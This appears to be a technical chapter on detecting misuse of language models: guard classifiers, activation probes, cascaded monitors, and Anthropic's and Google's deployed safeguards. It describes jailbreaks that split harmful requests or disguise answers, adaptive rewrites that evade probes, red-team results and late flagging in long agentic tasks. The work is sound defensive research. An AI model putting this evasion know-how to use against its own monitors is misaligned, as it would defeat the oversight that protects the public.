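The main cost of reasoning is delay, since a model generates its text one token at a time. A small dedicated detector shows how much time a developer can save by generating no text at all. Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026), in *GLiGuard*, present a detector with 0.3 billion parameters that works as follows:

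1. The detector receives a list of possible labels, such as "safe", "unsafe" and 14 categories of harm, followed by the text to judge.
2. It processes the whole input in one pass, so the labels can affect how it represents the text, and the text can affect how it represents the labels.
3. A small network turns the result for each label into a score, *s*.
4. For "safe" and "unsafe", the detector converts the scores into two probabilities that add up to 1. Several categories of harm can apply at once, so each gets its own probability, 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*)), and counts as present at 0.5 or more.
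5. The final verdict is "unsafe" if either the safety label or any category of harm points that way.

The last step makes the detector more sensitive. Compared with using the safety label alone, it raised the F1 score on HarmBench prompts from 95.8 to 99.0 but lowered the score on OpenAI's moderation dataset from 73.0 to 69.0.

Zaratiana and colleagues compared GLiGuard with six guard models of 7 to 27 billion parameters. GLiGuard's average F1 score on prompts was 87.7, compared with 89.4 for the best of the larger models. On responses, it averaged 82.7 against a best of 84.1. It did much worse on responses from XSTest, which is designed to reveal unnecessary refusals, scoring 74.3 while the 7-billion-parameter WildGuard scored 94.7. The developers say GLiGuard still reacts too strongly to harmless uses of alarming words. All of these scores depend on benchmark labels that people may dispute.

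GLiGuard was much faster than the larger models. It judged a text of 64 tokens in 26 milliseconds, while Qwen3Guard-8B took 426. For a text of 1,024 tokens, the times were 73 and 486 milliseconds. Qwen3Guard needed only 60 milliseconds more to handle 16 times as much text, which suggests that it spent most of its time writing the verdict. ShieldGemma, with 27 billion parameters, took 85 milliseconds on the short text because its verdict is a single word. A model that writes several paragraphs of reasoning before its verdict would take far longer than any of these.

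Researchers are trying to keep the benefits of reasoning without the delay. *DT-Guard* (2026) describes a detector that learns from written reasoning but, once in use, outputs only the user's intent, the category of harm and a safety label. The detector in *RealGuard* (2026) does its intermediate steps in the model's internal numbers instead of in words. A separate component can write a short explanation for auditing the decision.

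### OpenAI's two-tier monitor

OpenAI saves computing power by using its reasoning model, Safety Reasoner, selectively. Even so, OpenAI says that safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computing power in some launches. It sometimes runs Safety Reasoner while the reply is being generated, so that the user doesn't have to wait, and steps in if Safety Reasoner finds something unsafe.

The GPT-6 Astra card describes a two-tier monitor, a form of cascade, for biological, chemical and cybersecurity risks. Fast classifiers in the first tier scan every conversation and determine only whether it concerns one of those subjects. If any classifier flags it, the conversation goes to the second tier, a specially trained reasoning model similar to gpt-oss-safeguard. This model identifies which category of threat the response belongs to, if any, and blocks the response if that category is high-risk.

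In the file-sharing example, the first tier should flag the conversation for a closer look because it is about computer security. The reasoning model then has to determine whether the request is for routine help or for the kind of work that OpenAI restricts to approved users, such as large-scale automated searches for flaws.

The reasoning model can't catch a conversation that the first tier misses. Bayoumi and colleagues' first design failed similarly when its input classifier passed 116 harmful requests. OpenAI's first tier has an easier task, because recognising that a conversation is about biology is simpler than recognising that it is dangerous. OpenAI also describes its small classifiers for this task as high-recall, meaning they should miss very little even if they flag many harmless conversations.

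The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on. According to OpenAI, the system refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99% for Sol. These figures include both the model's own refusals and the monitor's blocks, so they don't show how much the monitor contributed.

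SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) compared versions of OpenAI's next flagship model that had the same underlying checkpoint but different safeguards. With the separate biological classifiers turned off, an early version rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening, though versions with the full production safeguards did refuse them. Earlier models, including GPT-6 Astra, had not shown this problem. After SecureBio reported it, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test.

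## What do a model's internal activations reveal about a request?

Each layer of a language model computes several thousand numbers for every token of a request. These numbers, called activations, carry the information that later layers use to produce the reply. A probe takes these activations as input, so it doesn't need to process the conversation again as a separate judge would.

### How a linear probe works

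A developer picks one layer and treats its activations for a token as a vector, *h*. In Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, *h* has 4,096 entries. The simplest kind of probe, a linear probe, has one weight for each entry, which together form a vector *w*, and one extra number called the bias, *b*. Its score is

*s* = *w* · *h* + *b*

The dot product *w* · *h* multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. Suppose *h* had only three entries, (2, −1, 3), with weights (0.5, 1, 1) and a bias of −1. The score *s* would be 1 − 1 + 3 − 1 = 2. The logistic function, *p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*)), turns this score into a probability of harm, here 0.88.

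The developer runs labelled harmful and harmless requests through the language model, saves the activations, and searches for the weights and bias that minimise the logistic loss, the same binary cross-entropy that Anthropic used for its output classifier. The loss is −log *p* for a harmful request (*y* = 1) and −log(1 − *p*) for a harmless one (*y* = 0). In the example, it is 0.13 if the request is harmful and 2.13 if it is harmless. Training leaves the language model unchanged and moves the weights at each step in proportion to (*y* − *p*)*h*, so a score of 0.88 on a harmless request changes them about seven times as much as the same score on a harmful one.

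*w* is a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures only how far *h* lies along it. A linear probe therefore works only if harmful and harmless requests differ along a single direction. Its accuracy can depend on the layer. In *NeuroBreak* (2025), the accuracy of a harmfulness probe rose from 76% in early layers to 93% in later ones.

A linear probe takes 4,096 multiplications to compute each score. Running Llama-3.1-8B takes about two million times as many for each token, or roughly one per parameter. According to Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, training a linear probe takes only a few hundred labelled examples.

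### Scoring a long text

A probe can score every token, but the developer has to make one decision about the whole text. Combining the scores is called pooling, and the simplest methods work poorly on long texts.

A probe that averages its scores across all tokens can miss a short harmful request in a long text. Suppose a harmful request takes up 20 tokens of a 10,000-token text, those 20 tokens score +5 each, the other 9,980 score −1 each, and an average above 0 counts as harmful. The average is (20 × 5 − 9,980) / 10,000, or about −0.99. The probe misses the request because this is below 0, and only slightly above the −1 that a text with no harmful request would average.

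The maximum score is +5, which reveals the request immediately. But taking the maximum also means that any harmless token can cause a false alarm. If each token has a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing so, independently of the others, the probe flags a harmless 10,000-token text with probability 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^10,000, or about 9.5%. For a million tokens, the probability is over 99.9%. Neighbouring tokens tend to have similar scores, so the real probabilities should be lower, but they still grow with length.

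One compromise is to average over short runs of tokens and take the highest average. With runs of ten, the harmful passage still scores +5 if its tokens are next to each other. A single stray token at +5 among nine at −1 averages only −0.4, so it no longer causes a false alarm.

Another option is attention pooling, in which the probe learns how much weight to give each token. If it gives the harmful tokens 1,000 times as much weight as the others, the weighted average in the example rises to +3. But if the same 20 tokens appear in a million-token text, the average falls to −0.88, because the small weights on the other tokens add up.

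### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

In January 2026, Kramár and colleagues reported addressing this problem with probes built to detect cyberattack requests sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which accepts prompts of about a million tokens.

The training set had 3,175 examples: 1,928 short attack requests, 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 attacks spread over several turns. Cybersecurity experts selected and labelled the short attacks. The probes used activations from the model's middle layer. The team trained each probe design 100 times from different random starting points and kept the version that did best on separate validation data.

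The team also used the validation data to set the threshold. They weighted a false positive on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, and 25 times as heavily as a false positive on a harmless cybersecurity question. Attacks are very rare in real traffic, so even a small false positive rate on ordinary prompts would affect far more people than there are attackers.

To test long inputs, the team combined harmful requests with entire code repositories. The table shows results for five probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to act as a judge.

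| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 43.4% |
| MultiMax probe | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% | 30.5% | 44.8% |
| Rolling attention probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
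| Attention probe trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 20.7% |

The linear probe with averaging missed nearly every long attack. The attention probe also failed on long attacks, although it had caught 90% of the short ones. We would expect this from the arithmetic of pooling.

MultiMax was the team's first solution. A small neural network transforms each token's activations into a shorter vector, *y*. The probe has several "heads", each with its own learned weights, *v*, and each head keeps only its highest score in the text:

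score = Σ max(*v_k* · *y_1*, …, *v_k* · *y_n*), summed over the heads *k*

MultiMax uses a maximum, which extra harmless text can't lower, so it missed only 0.4% of the long attacks. But it flagged 7.8% of the long harmless prompts, far too many for a public service.

The probe the team selected for further tests takes an attention-weighted average over every run of ten tokens and uses the highest one. It missed a few more long attacks than MultiMax but had less than a sixth as many false positives on long prompts. Training the ordinary attention probe on long inputs worked about as well, but it made training cost 22 times as much because the activations no longer fitted in the chips' memory.

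The team also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the best programs so far, to search for better designs. AlphaEvolve tried about 2,500 designs and produced a version of MultiMax without having been given one. Its best probe performed about as well as the rolling attention probe, and the difference was not statistically significant.

The new designs solved the length problem but helped much less with other unfamiliar inputs. In the multi-turn test, the selected probe missed 26.3% of conversations that began innocently and gradually became malicious, about twice as many as Flash missed. Its training data included only 41 such attacks, which may explain part of the difference. But Flash flagged 19.7% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security, while the probe flagged 11.5%.

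For the adaptive test, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote attack requests to disguise their purpose. Rewriting can make a harmful request harmless, so an attack counted only if Gemini's answer to the rewritten request was at least as harmful as the answer that a version without safety training gave to the original. The selected probe missed 42.5% of these attacks and Flash missed 20.7%. In earlier trials, letting the attacking model learn from its failures over several attempts worked no better than making the same number of fresh attempts, so the final test used one rewrite per request. Someone who studied the probe for weeks might evade it more often.

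Kramár and colleagues paired a probe with a judge, Gemini Flash, because probes and judges make different mistakes. Their system uses the probe's classification when its score is very low or very high and sends the remaining prompts to Flash. The best pairing had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. The paper gives the share of prompts sent to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. The saving is well established, but the improvement in accuracy is less certain because the margins of error overlap. Pairing the probe with the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro gave worse results than pairing it with Flash at every level of cost.

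The study informed the design of the cyber-misuse probes that Google has since deployed in public versions of Gemini. Anthropic also uses probes in Constitutional Classifiers++ and on Claude Fable 5. The Gemini study measured error rates on test sets rather than live traffic. It covered only users' inputs, so it doesn't show how well a probe would detect harm in the model's replies.

### A probe for long coding sessions

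*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that covers both requests and replies. The researchers built it at Reflection AI for the company's Beam model and trained it on 52,387 conversations, many of them long sessions in which a model writes code and runs commands.

The probe updates a small running summary of the conversation at every token, so it can account for earlier messages in its score without rereading them. For training, a language model split each conversation into chunks, such as one request or one action, and labelled each chunk separately, which is more precise than giving the whole conversation a single label. This produced more than a million labelled chunks. Training gives most weight to the highest-scoring tokens in each chunk, which teaches the probe to raise its score somewhere in a harmful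 chunk and keep it low throughout a harmless one.

The team set the threshold so that the probe flagged at most 5% of harmless validation sessions. At that threshold, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful chunks in the test set, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a general language model that judged the same chunks using a written policy. The probe flagged 5.4% of harmless test sessions and 0.56% of a separate set of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions.

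These are strong results for such a small detector, but the test was probably easier than real traffic in one respect. The team excluded chunks from the scores when the labelling model didn't produce a clear answer. The probe's advantage also didn't extend to isolated cybersecurity requests, where the language models did better when false positives had to stay low.

The team also replayed attacks that had succeeded against Beam without the probe. Adding the probe cut the share of attempts that succeeded and went undetected from 8.27% to 0.56%. The attacker had never faced the probe and so had no chance to adjust to it.

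Alfano's team measured how much a probe slows a model on working hardware. With 64 simultaneous users and the probe sharing a chip with the model, output fell by 4.8%, and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Moving the probe to a fifth chip reduced the loss to 0.6%, but the operator had to pay for that chip.

### Combining simpler concepts with rules

A probe trained on a broad category such as "cybercrime" doesn't show which part of a request triggered it, and developers need new training examples to change the policy. *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) argues that broad training sets also cause false positives. For instance, a detector trained on hate speech may flag a harmless discussion of ethnic cultures because the subject is similar.

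GAVEL instead detects simpler concepts, which the researchers call cognitive elements, and combines them with written rules. Examples of elements are making a threat, handling a payment and telling somebody to click on something. The system works as follows:

1. For each element, a person or a language model writes a set of short example sentences.
2. The monitored model receives each sentence with an instruction to think about the element while revising it. Activations from the revision become training data. This worked better than just feeding the sentences to the model.
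3. A classifier learns to give each element its own probability, so several can be present at the same token.
4. While the model is in use, GAVEL records which elements have appeared and checks them against the rules.

Under one rule for phishing, the system refuses if the model is creating content and that content includes an instruction to click on something, grant access or give personal information. None of these four elements is suspicious alone. An alert shows which elements were present, and a developer can edit the rule without retraining the classifier.

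Precision then depends on the rule. A clinic's message asking patients to click a link to confirm an appointment would seem to meet the phishing rule too. The experiments typically looked for elements anywhere in the conversation, so two unrelated passages might together satisfy a rule. A developer could add conditions to exclude such cases, but each new condition could also make the rule miss real phishing messages.

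The classifier was trained on only one element at a time, but it also seems to work when several occur together. Of the malicious conversations it detected, 54% had tokens with more than one element. Rozenfeld and colleagues have published their code and data so that organisations can share rules, as security teams already do for detecting malicious software.

### Knowledge of harm or familiar wording?

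A probe can separate harmful from harmless examples without measuring harm. If every harmful example in the training set begins with "How to" and none of the harmless ones do, a probe that only detects "How to" will classify the whole set correctly.

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found strong evidence of this problem. They trained each probe on one set of malicious prompts and one set of harmless prompts. Accuracy was above 98% on new prompts from the same two sets but fell sharply on other sets. One probe on Llama-3.1-8B recognised only 29.0% of the harmful requests in HarmBench and 41.7% of those in AdvBench, a similar collection. Probes on larger models did no better.

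Three further tests suggested what the probes had learned:

- A simple classifier that counted words and short phrases, with no access to activations, scored above 95% on most of the familiar data.
- The team replaced the harmful part of each request and kept the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The Llama probe for AdvBench recognised only 20.6% of these altered requests as harmless. When the team then reworded them, the figure rose to 96.0%.
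- On safe prompts from XSTest that contain alarming words, such as a question about killing a Python process, the probes had false positive rates of 40% to 80%.

Further evidence is that a probe on Llama's first layer was 97.9% accurate on familiar data, although the model had done very little processing by then.

The models did much better when the team asked them directly whether a prompt was harmful. Llama-3.1-8B classified more than 99% of AdvBench and HarmBench correctly and made no mistakes on two sets of ordinary instructions. These were fairly easy cases, because the harmful requests were blatant and the harmless ones were unrelated to danger. Still, the model had information about harm that the probe did not detect.

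Wang and colleagues conclude that probes inherently learn superficial patterns. Their experiments don't quite establish this, because they used only two datasets in training, and a probe could tell these apart by any other difference between them as well as by harmfulness. Other researchers have tried to fix this by training probes on more varied examples.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, combined 18 datasets with 105,000 prompts and tested probes on each dataset after training on the others. The main measure was AUC, the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. A linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.996 on familiar datasets and 0.912 on unseen ones. In the unseen test, it recognised 90.8% of AdvBench prompts as harmful but only 42.8% of HarmBench prompts. The AdvBench figure was much higher than Wang's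 for the same model. Both studies used activations from the model's final layer but trained different types of classifier on them, so the training data may not account for all of the improvement.

Variety therefore seems to help a lot without solving the problem. Fomin could identify which dataset a prompt came from 89% of the time using the same activations. Several datasets contained only harmful or only harmless prompts, so recognising the dataset was often enough to get the label right. Seven standard methods for removing such shortcuts failed to close the gap.

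The same study compared the probe with Llama Guard, which reads only text. At similar false positive rates of 3% to 4%, Llama Guard caught 97.4% of plain harmful requests and the probe caught 64.7%. On jailbreaks, Llama Guard caught only 28.9% and the probe caught 59.5%. A text classifier trained for a particular kind of request can easily beat a probe, even though the probe has access to the model's activations.

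Tsatsos trained probes on XSTest, a small set of prompts in which alarming words don't help separate harmful requests from harmless ones. For example, it pairs questions about how to kill a Python process with questions about how to kill a person. Probes on four models had AUCs of 0.88 to 0.93 on types of prompt they hadn't seen, while the best classifier using only the text reached 0.73. The activations must therefore contain something more useful than the words alone.

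Much of this advantage disappeared on prompts from another benchmark, OR-Bench, where the probes' AUCs ranged from 0.67 to 0.84, compared with 0.64 for the text classifier. The probes flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions, but 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous. Thresholds that caught 90% of unsafe XSTest prompts caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench, so a developer who moves a probe to a new kind of traffic should expect to set the threshold again.

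Similar evidence comes from probes that predict which abilities a request calls for, rather than whether it is harmful. *Structured but Silent* (2026) reports that on prompts with deliberately misleading wording, probes on Llama-3.1-8B were 60% accurate, while classifiers that used only the text were at most 39% accurate. The misleading wording still lowered the probes' accuracy, which was 94% on ordinary prompts.

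### Getting more of the model's knowledge into the probe

Models judge harm well when asked, so a developer might ask the model whether a request is harmful and then read its activations. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, tested this by following the user's message with a short instruction to classify the input as malicious or benign. A probe reads the activations at the end of the instruction. The system then discards the instruction and its activations, so the reply to the user stays the same.

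This raised AUC on unfamiliar datasets by 3.8 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B and 3.2 for Gemma-4-12B, but only 0.6 for Qwen3.5-9B, which was already close to the maximum. Telling the model to choose between "A" and "B", with no explanation of either label, worked almost as well, so the gain may not come from bringing out the model's knowledge of harm. Naming the real categories helped mainly when the threshold allowed very few false positives. David and Fomin don't claim that their probe measures true harmfulness, and such a claim would be premature given the A/B result.

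There is also a more direct way to check whether the model uses the direction that a probe has found. Let *u* be the vector *w* scaled to a length of 1. While the model runs, a researcher replaces each activation vector *h* with

*h* − (*h* · *u*)*u*

This removes everything the probe could measure and leaves the rest unchanged. If the model then stops refusing harmful requests, its refusals depended on that direction. If nothing changes, the probe may have found something that only accompanies harm, or later layers may have rebuilt the missing information. Pushing the activations further along *u* is a weaker test, because a large enough push can change a model's behaviour even if the model doesn't normally use that direction.

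A probe can be a useful detector without passing this check, as long as it measures something that reliably accompanies harm in the traffic it screens. But high accuracy on a test set doesn't show that the connection will hold for a new type of user, a new attack or an updated model.

It is also unclear how much a monitor gains from using the model's original activations instead of activations from processing the same text again in a different form. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on tasks other than misuse detection, such as detecting when a user's hint had changed a model's answer. Monitors with the original computations did better than the best alternative, but by no more than 0.014 in AUC. If the same holds for misuse requests, the main advantage of using the original activations is that the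 model has already computed them.

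## How are detectors combined to check all traffic?

A probe uses almost no compute but makes more mistakes than a good classifier, which takes a lot of compute to run on every message. A cascade therefore runs the probe on all traffic and sends only the messages it flags to the classifier. For example, Google DeepMind paired a probe with Gemini Flash.

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++, published in January 2026, is a cascade built for a commercial service. Cunningham and colleagues first made the classifier harder to get past, which made it more expensive to run, and then looked for ways to reduce that expense.

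### Judging the request and the response together

Anthropic's 2025 system had one classifier for requests and another for responses, and neither received the whole exchange. Further testing revealed two kinds of jailbreak that exploited this. In one, the attacker scattered pieces of a harmful request through a longer, innocent-looking text and left the model to reassemble them. In the other, the attacker had the model disguise its answer, for example by calling chemicals "food flavorings", so that a classifier that received only the answer might mistake it for a recipe.

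Both tricks also make the model's answers worse. In tests of two such attacks on Claude Opus 4, accuracy on GPQA questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. The gap between the two results suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

The team replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It scores the request alone, then scores the exchange so far after each batch of tokens the model writes. It needed no special training because the existing input classifier worked well when also given the response.

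Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the exchange classifier cut successful jailbreaks by more than half. This claim seems to be based on tests in which red-teamers tried to get the old and new systems to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got answers to more than five questions, each with at least half the detail that an unrestricted model gave. Red-teamers found 13 in about 695,000 attempts on the old system (0.0187 per thousand) and 2 in 226,000 on the new one (0.0089 per thousand).

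The rate is based on only two successes, and a third would have reduced the improvement to 29%. But the time attackers needed also suggests an improvement. They found four jailbreaks that worked on all eight questions on the old system, after 27 hours on average, and only one on the new system, after 100 hours.

The exchange classifier needed 50% more computation than the two classifiers it replaced. The old system used a smaller model to check responses, while the new one used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku for everything.

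### Adding a cheaper first stage

The team's first cascade put a small classifier in front of a larger one. The small classifier cost about a third as much to run and passed roughly 10% of traffic to the second stage. A false positive in the first stage triggers a second check rather than a refusal, so the developer can set a low threshold there without annoying many users.

If the larger classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, this cascade uses an average of about 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units. The small classifier in the first stage accounts for 77% of that, so any further large saving had to come from that stage.

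The full cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier. Much of the saving came from a newer, more efficient model in the second stage, which would have cut compute threefold on its own. The cascade was about as robust as the exchange classifier, with five high-risk vulnerabilities found in 569,000 attempts.

### Using a probe as the first stage

With a probe, the first stage needs almost no extra computation, even if the probe uses every layer of the model. According to figures from Cunningham and colleagues, such a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 21,000 times less computation than a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

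The team trained its probe on activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 because probes on fewer layers did worse. They tested it on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work was not in the training data. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the probe, fewer than against the small classifier and slightly more than against the larger one. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests.

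Two changes to the training mattered a lot. The first was to average the probe's scores over 16 neighbouring tokens. The second was to give the tokens unequal weight in the loss. If *z_t* is the averaged score at token *t*, the token's weight is

*w_t* = exp(*z_t*) / Σ exp(*z_i*), summed over all tokens *i*

If a response has only three scores, −4, −4 and 3, the third gets 99.8% of the weight in the loss. When the response is harmful, the probe is barely penalized for scoring the opening as harmless, which it may well have been. When the response is harmless, nearly all of the loss comes from the one false alarm, and training corrects it strongly. The loss for Anthropic's 2025 output classifier had no such weighting.

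The probe and the text classifiers also made different mistakes. On jailbreak attempts, the two text classifiers' scores agreed more with each other than the probe's scores did with the larger classifier's. Averaging the probe's scores with the larger classifier's worked better than using either alone. The team chose the best weights using the test data, which makes the result look slightly better than it should, but equal weights did nearly as well.

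The final system, built to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5, therefore keeps the probe's score after escalation:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

These are raw scores, before the logistic function turns them into probabilities. Suppose the probe's score is 2 and the classifier's is −3. The probe alone would put the probability of harm at 88%. The final score is 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25, which corresponds to 44%, so a strongly negative classifier score can outweigh a positive probe score. Although the weights are nearly equal, a detector that tends to produce scores further from zero will affect the result more.

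### Costs and results

The table compares the four designs. The compute column covers only the safeguards, with the old pair of classifiers set at 100%.

| System | Compute | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
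| Cascade of probe and classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The final system cost about 40 times less than the exchange classifier. To see where the saving comes from, take one million exchanges and let one unit be the cost of running the original exchange classifier on one of them:

1. The exchange classifier checks everything, at a cost of 1,000,000 units.
2. In the cascade, the probe scores all one million exchanges for almost nothing and escalates 5.5% of them, or 55,000. At one unit each, the cost would be 55,000 units, an 18-fold saving.
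3. The newer second-stage classifier costs about a third of a unit, which brings the total to roughly 18,000 units, a 55-fold saving.

A 40-fold saving corresponds to 25,000 units, so this estimate is a bit too optimistic. This may be because suspicious exchanges are longer than average and take more compute to check.

At a refusal rate of 0.05%, the system would refuse 500 of the million exchanges. If it refused everything the probe flagged, it would refuse 55,000. The second check therefore lets through more than 99% of the exchanges the probe escalates.

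The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a shadow deployment in December 2025, in which the system scored real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic without affecting it. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the 0.38% reported for the 2025 system, but the improvement in the table is smaller because their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%. The final system refused slightly more than the two designs before it, so adding the probe did not reduce refusals, though it reduced the computation needed and probably improved robustness. Anthropic's announcement describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but in the paper it includes all refusals, right or wrong, so the share of traffic wrongly refused is at most 0.05%.

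Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no jailbreak that answered all eight questions at half the detail of an unrestricted model. That is the best result of the four, although one success is too few to estimate the rate precisely. The earlier cascade's record is also a reason for caution. No jailbreak from the bounty programme got fully detailed answers to every question, but experts outside the programme later found universal jailbreaks with a lot of effort and automated tools.

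### Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, Anthropic used the same design on a far more capable model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 explains that the two have the same weights. Fable 5 is available to everyone and has extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5 lacks some of those safeguards, and Anthropic offers it only to vetted partners.

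Anthropic therefore didn't have to train a second, weaker model for the public. It can give a vetted biologist more access by switching off one set of classifiers and leaving the others on. But anyone who gets past Fable 5's detectors can use all of the model's abilities.

For cybersecurity, a probe screens all of Fable 5's traffic and escalates what looks suspicious to a separate language model trained as a classifier. Blocking depends on both the probe's score and the classifier's. Anthropic started the training data with real examples of prohibited exchanges, added variations that imitated the jailbreaks it worried about most, and then kept adding attacks from automated red-teamers. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model acts as an agent, because those make large-scale abuse possible.

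At launch, the new classifiers covered four areas:

- Cybersecurity, including writing exploits and other parts of an attack, such as exploring a target and moving through its network.
- Biology and chemistry, where Anthropic chose to redirect most requests for the time being.
- Distillation, which means collecting a model's answers on a large scale to train a competing model.
- Frontier language-model development, such as building the infrastructure for large training runs.

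Anthropic's older classifiers for chemical and biological weapons stayed in place as well.

When one of Fable 5's new classifiers flags a request in Anthropic's apps, Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead and the user gets a notice. Anthropic said at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure isn't comparable with the 0.05% for Constitutional Classifiers++, because a session can contain many exchanges and Fable 5's classifiers cover whole fields of ordinary work, while the earlier ones covered only weapons. Anthropic said it had made the safeguards broad so that it could release the model sooner.

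The launch tests suggested that the cyber safeguards were hard to get past. An automated attacker that could rewind and try again after each block completed 5% of a set of short offensive tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 and 73% on Opus 4.7. A public bug bounty drew about 100,000 attempts and produced two jailbreaks for single tasks but no universal one. But the bounty used Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards, and participants could not rewind after a block or automate their attacks through Anthropic's API.

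The UK AI Security Institute made faster progress. Within a few hours, its testers had a jailbreak for single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes complete several steps of an agentic attack, but not reliably a whole one. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that Anthropic suspended the model later that month and restored it by 1 July with an additional classifier.

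### Late flags in long tasks

Anthropic tested the cyber safeguards on long tasks using ExploitBench, a public test of hacking ability. It uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch for the flaw, and has up to 300 turns to build a working exploit. In each turn it can take an action and receive the result. Anthropic ran each task five times in each of two settings, for a total of 410 episodes. Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of them, after an average of 27 turns.

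That is a very high detection rate, but detection took a while, and some episodes may have taken much longer than average. If every turn had the same 1-in-27 chance of raising a flag, about a tenth of the episodes would run past turn 60 without a flag.

How much the delay matters depends on what the model can do before the flag. Building a browser exploit takes many steps, and the early ones are probably mostly reading code and setting up tools. Anthropic also reports that Fable 5 made no progress on its cyber evaluations when the classifiers simply blocked responses, though those evaluations didn't include attempts to evade the safeguards. In other tasks, the damage could come much earlier. A model that already has access to a company's server could copy or delete files in far fewer than 27 turns.

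Some delay in flagging an attack is hard to avoid, because its first steps can look just like ordinary engineering. The security firm 10a Labs spent about 20 hours trying to get a model with these safeguards to produce ransomware and failed. It found that the classifiers reacted to the overall pattern once enough pieces had appeared together, not only to risky words. A lower threshold would flag attacks sooner but also interrupt more programmers whose harmless work begins the same way.

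Late flags also cause problems for harmless users, because a weaker model may take over when a legitimate task is well under way. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text that the user never typed can trigger the switch.

### What to do with a flagged exchange

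A developer can refuse a flagged request, stop the response partway, hand the request to a weaker model, or let the exchange continue and log it for review.

Refusing before the response begins prevents harmful output, but it also leaves any harmless user who is blocked without an answer. Anthropic refuses with no fallback when someone tries to extract Fable's hidden reasoning. Attackers can also learn from a refusal that their attempt failed, then adjust it and try again. To make such probing more expensive, Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before any output. It does this for biology, distillation and language-model development, where its false positive rates were lowest as of September 2026.

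If the harm becomes clear only from the response, the system has to stop the response partway. Stopping it can't undo what came before, which matters most when an agent has already run commands.

With fallback, a false positive does much less harm, because a student whose harmless chemistry question is flagged still gets an answer from a good model. The developer can therefore use a lower threshold and a wider safety margin. A service that refused something in one session out of twenty would frustrate many people, but they may tolerate one that sometimes gives a slightly weaker answer.

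However, the fallback model has to be safe enough for the request. Because the classifiers fired so consistently on cyber tasks, Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 gave attackers no uplift over Opus 4.8. That reasoning works only if Opus 4.8's own abilities and safeguards are acceptable. The need for a safe fallback may explain why Anthropic sends flagged biology and language-model requests to the newer Opus 5 but still sends offensive cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8. In a test of building exploits for the Firefox browser with safeguards off, Opus 5 succeeded in 52.4% of trials and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%.

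Fallback isn't automatic for software developers who reach Fable through the programming interface. They have to switch it on, and until they do, a flagged request returns only a reason for the block, so an unattended agent could stop. After a fallback in the apps, the conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back, and the same flagged text may then trigger another fallback if it is still in the conversation.

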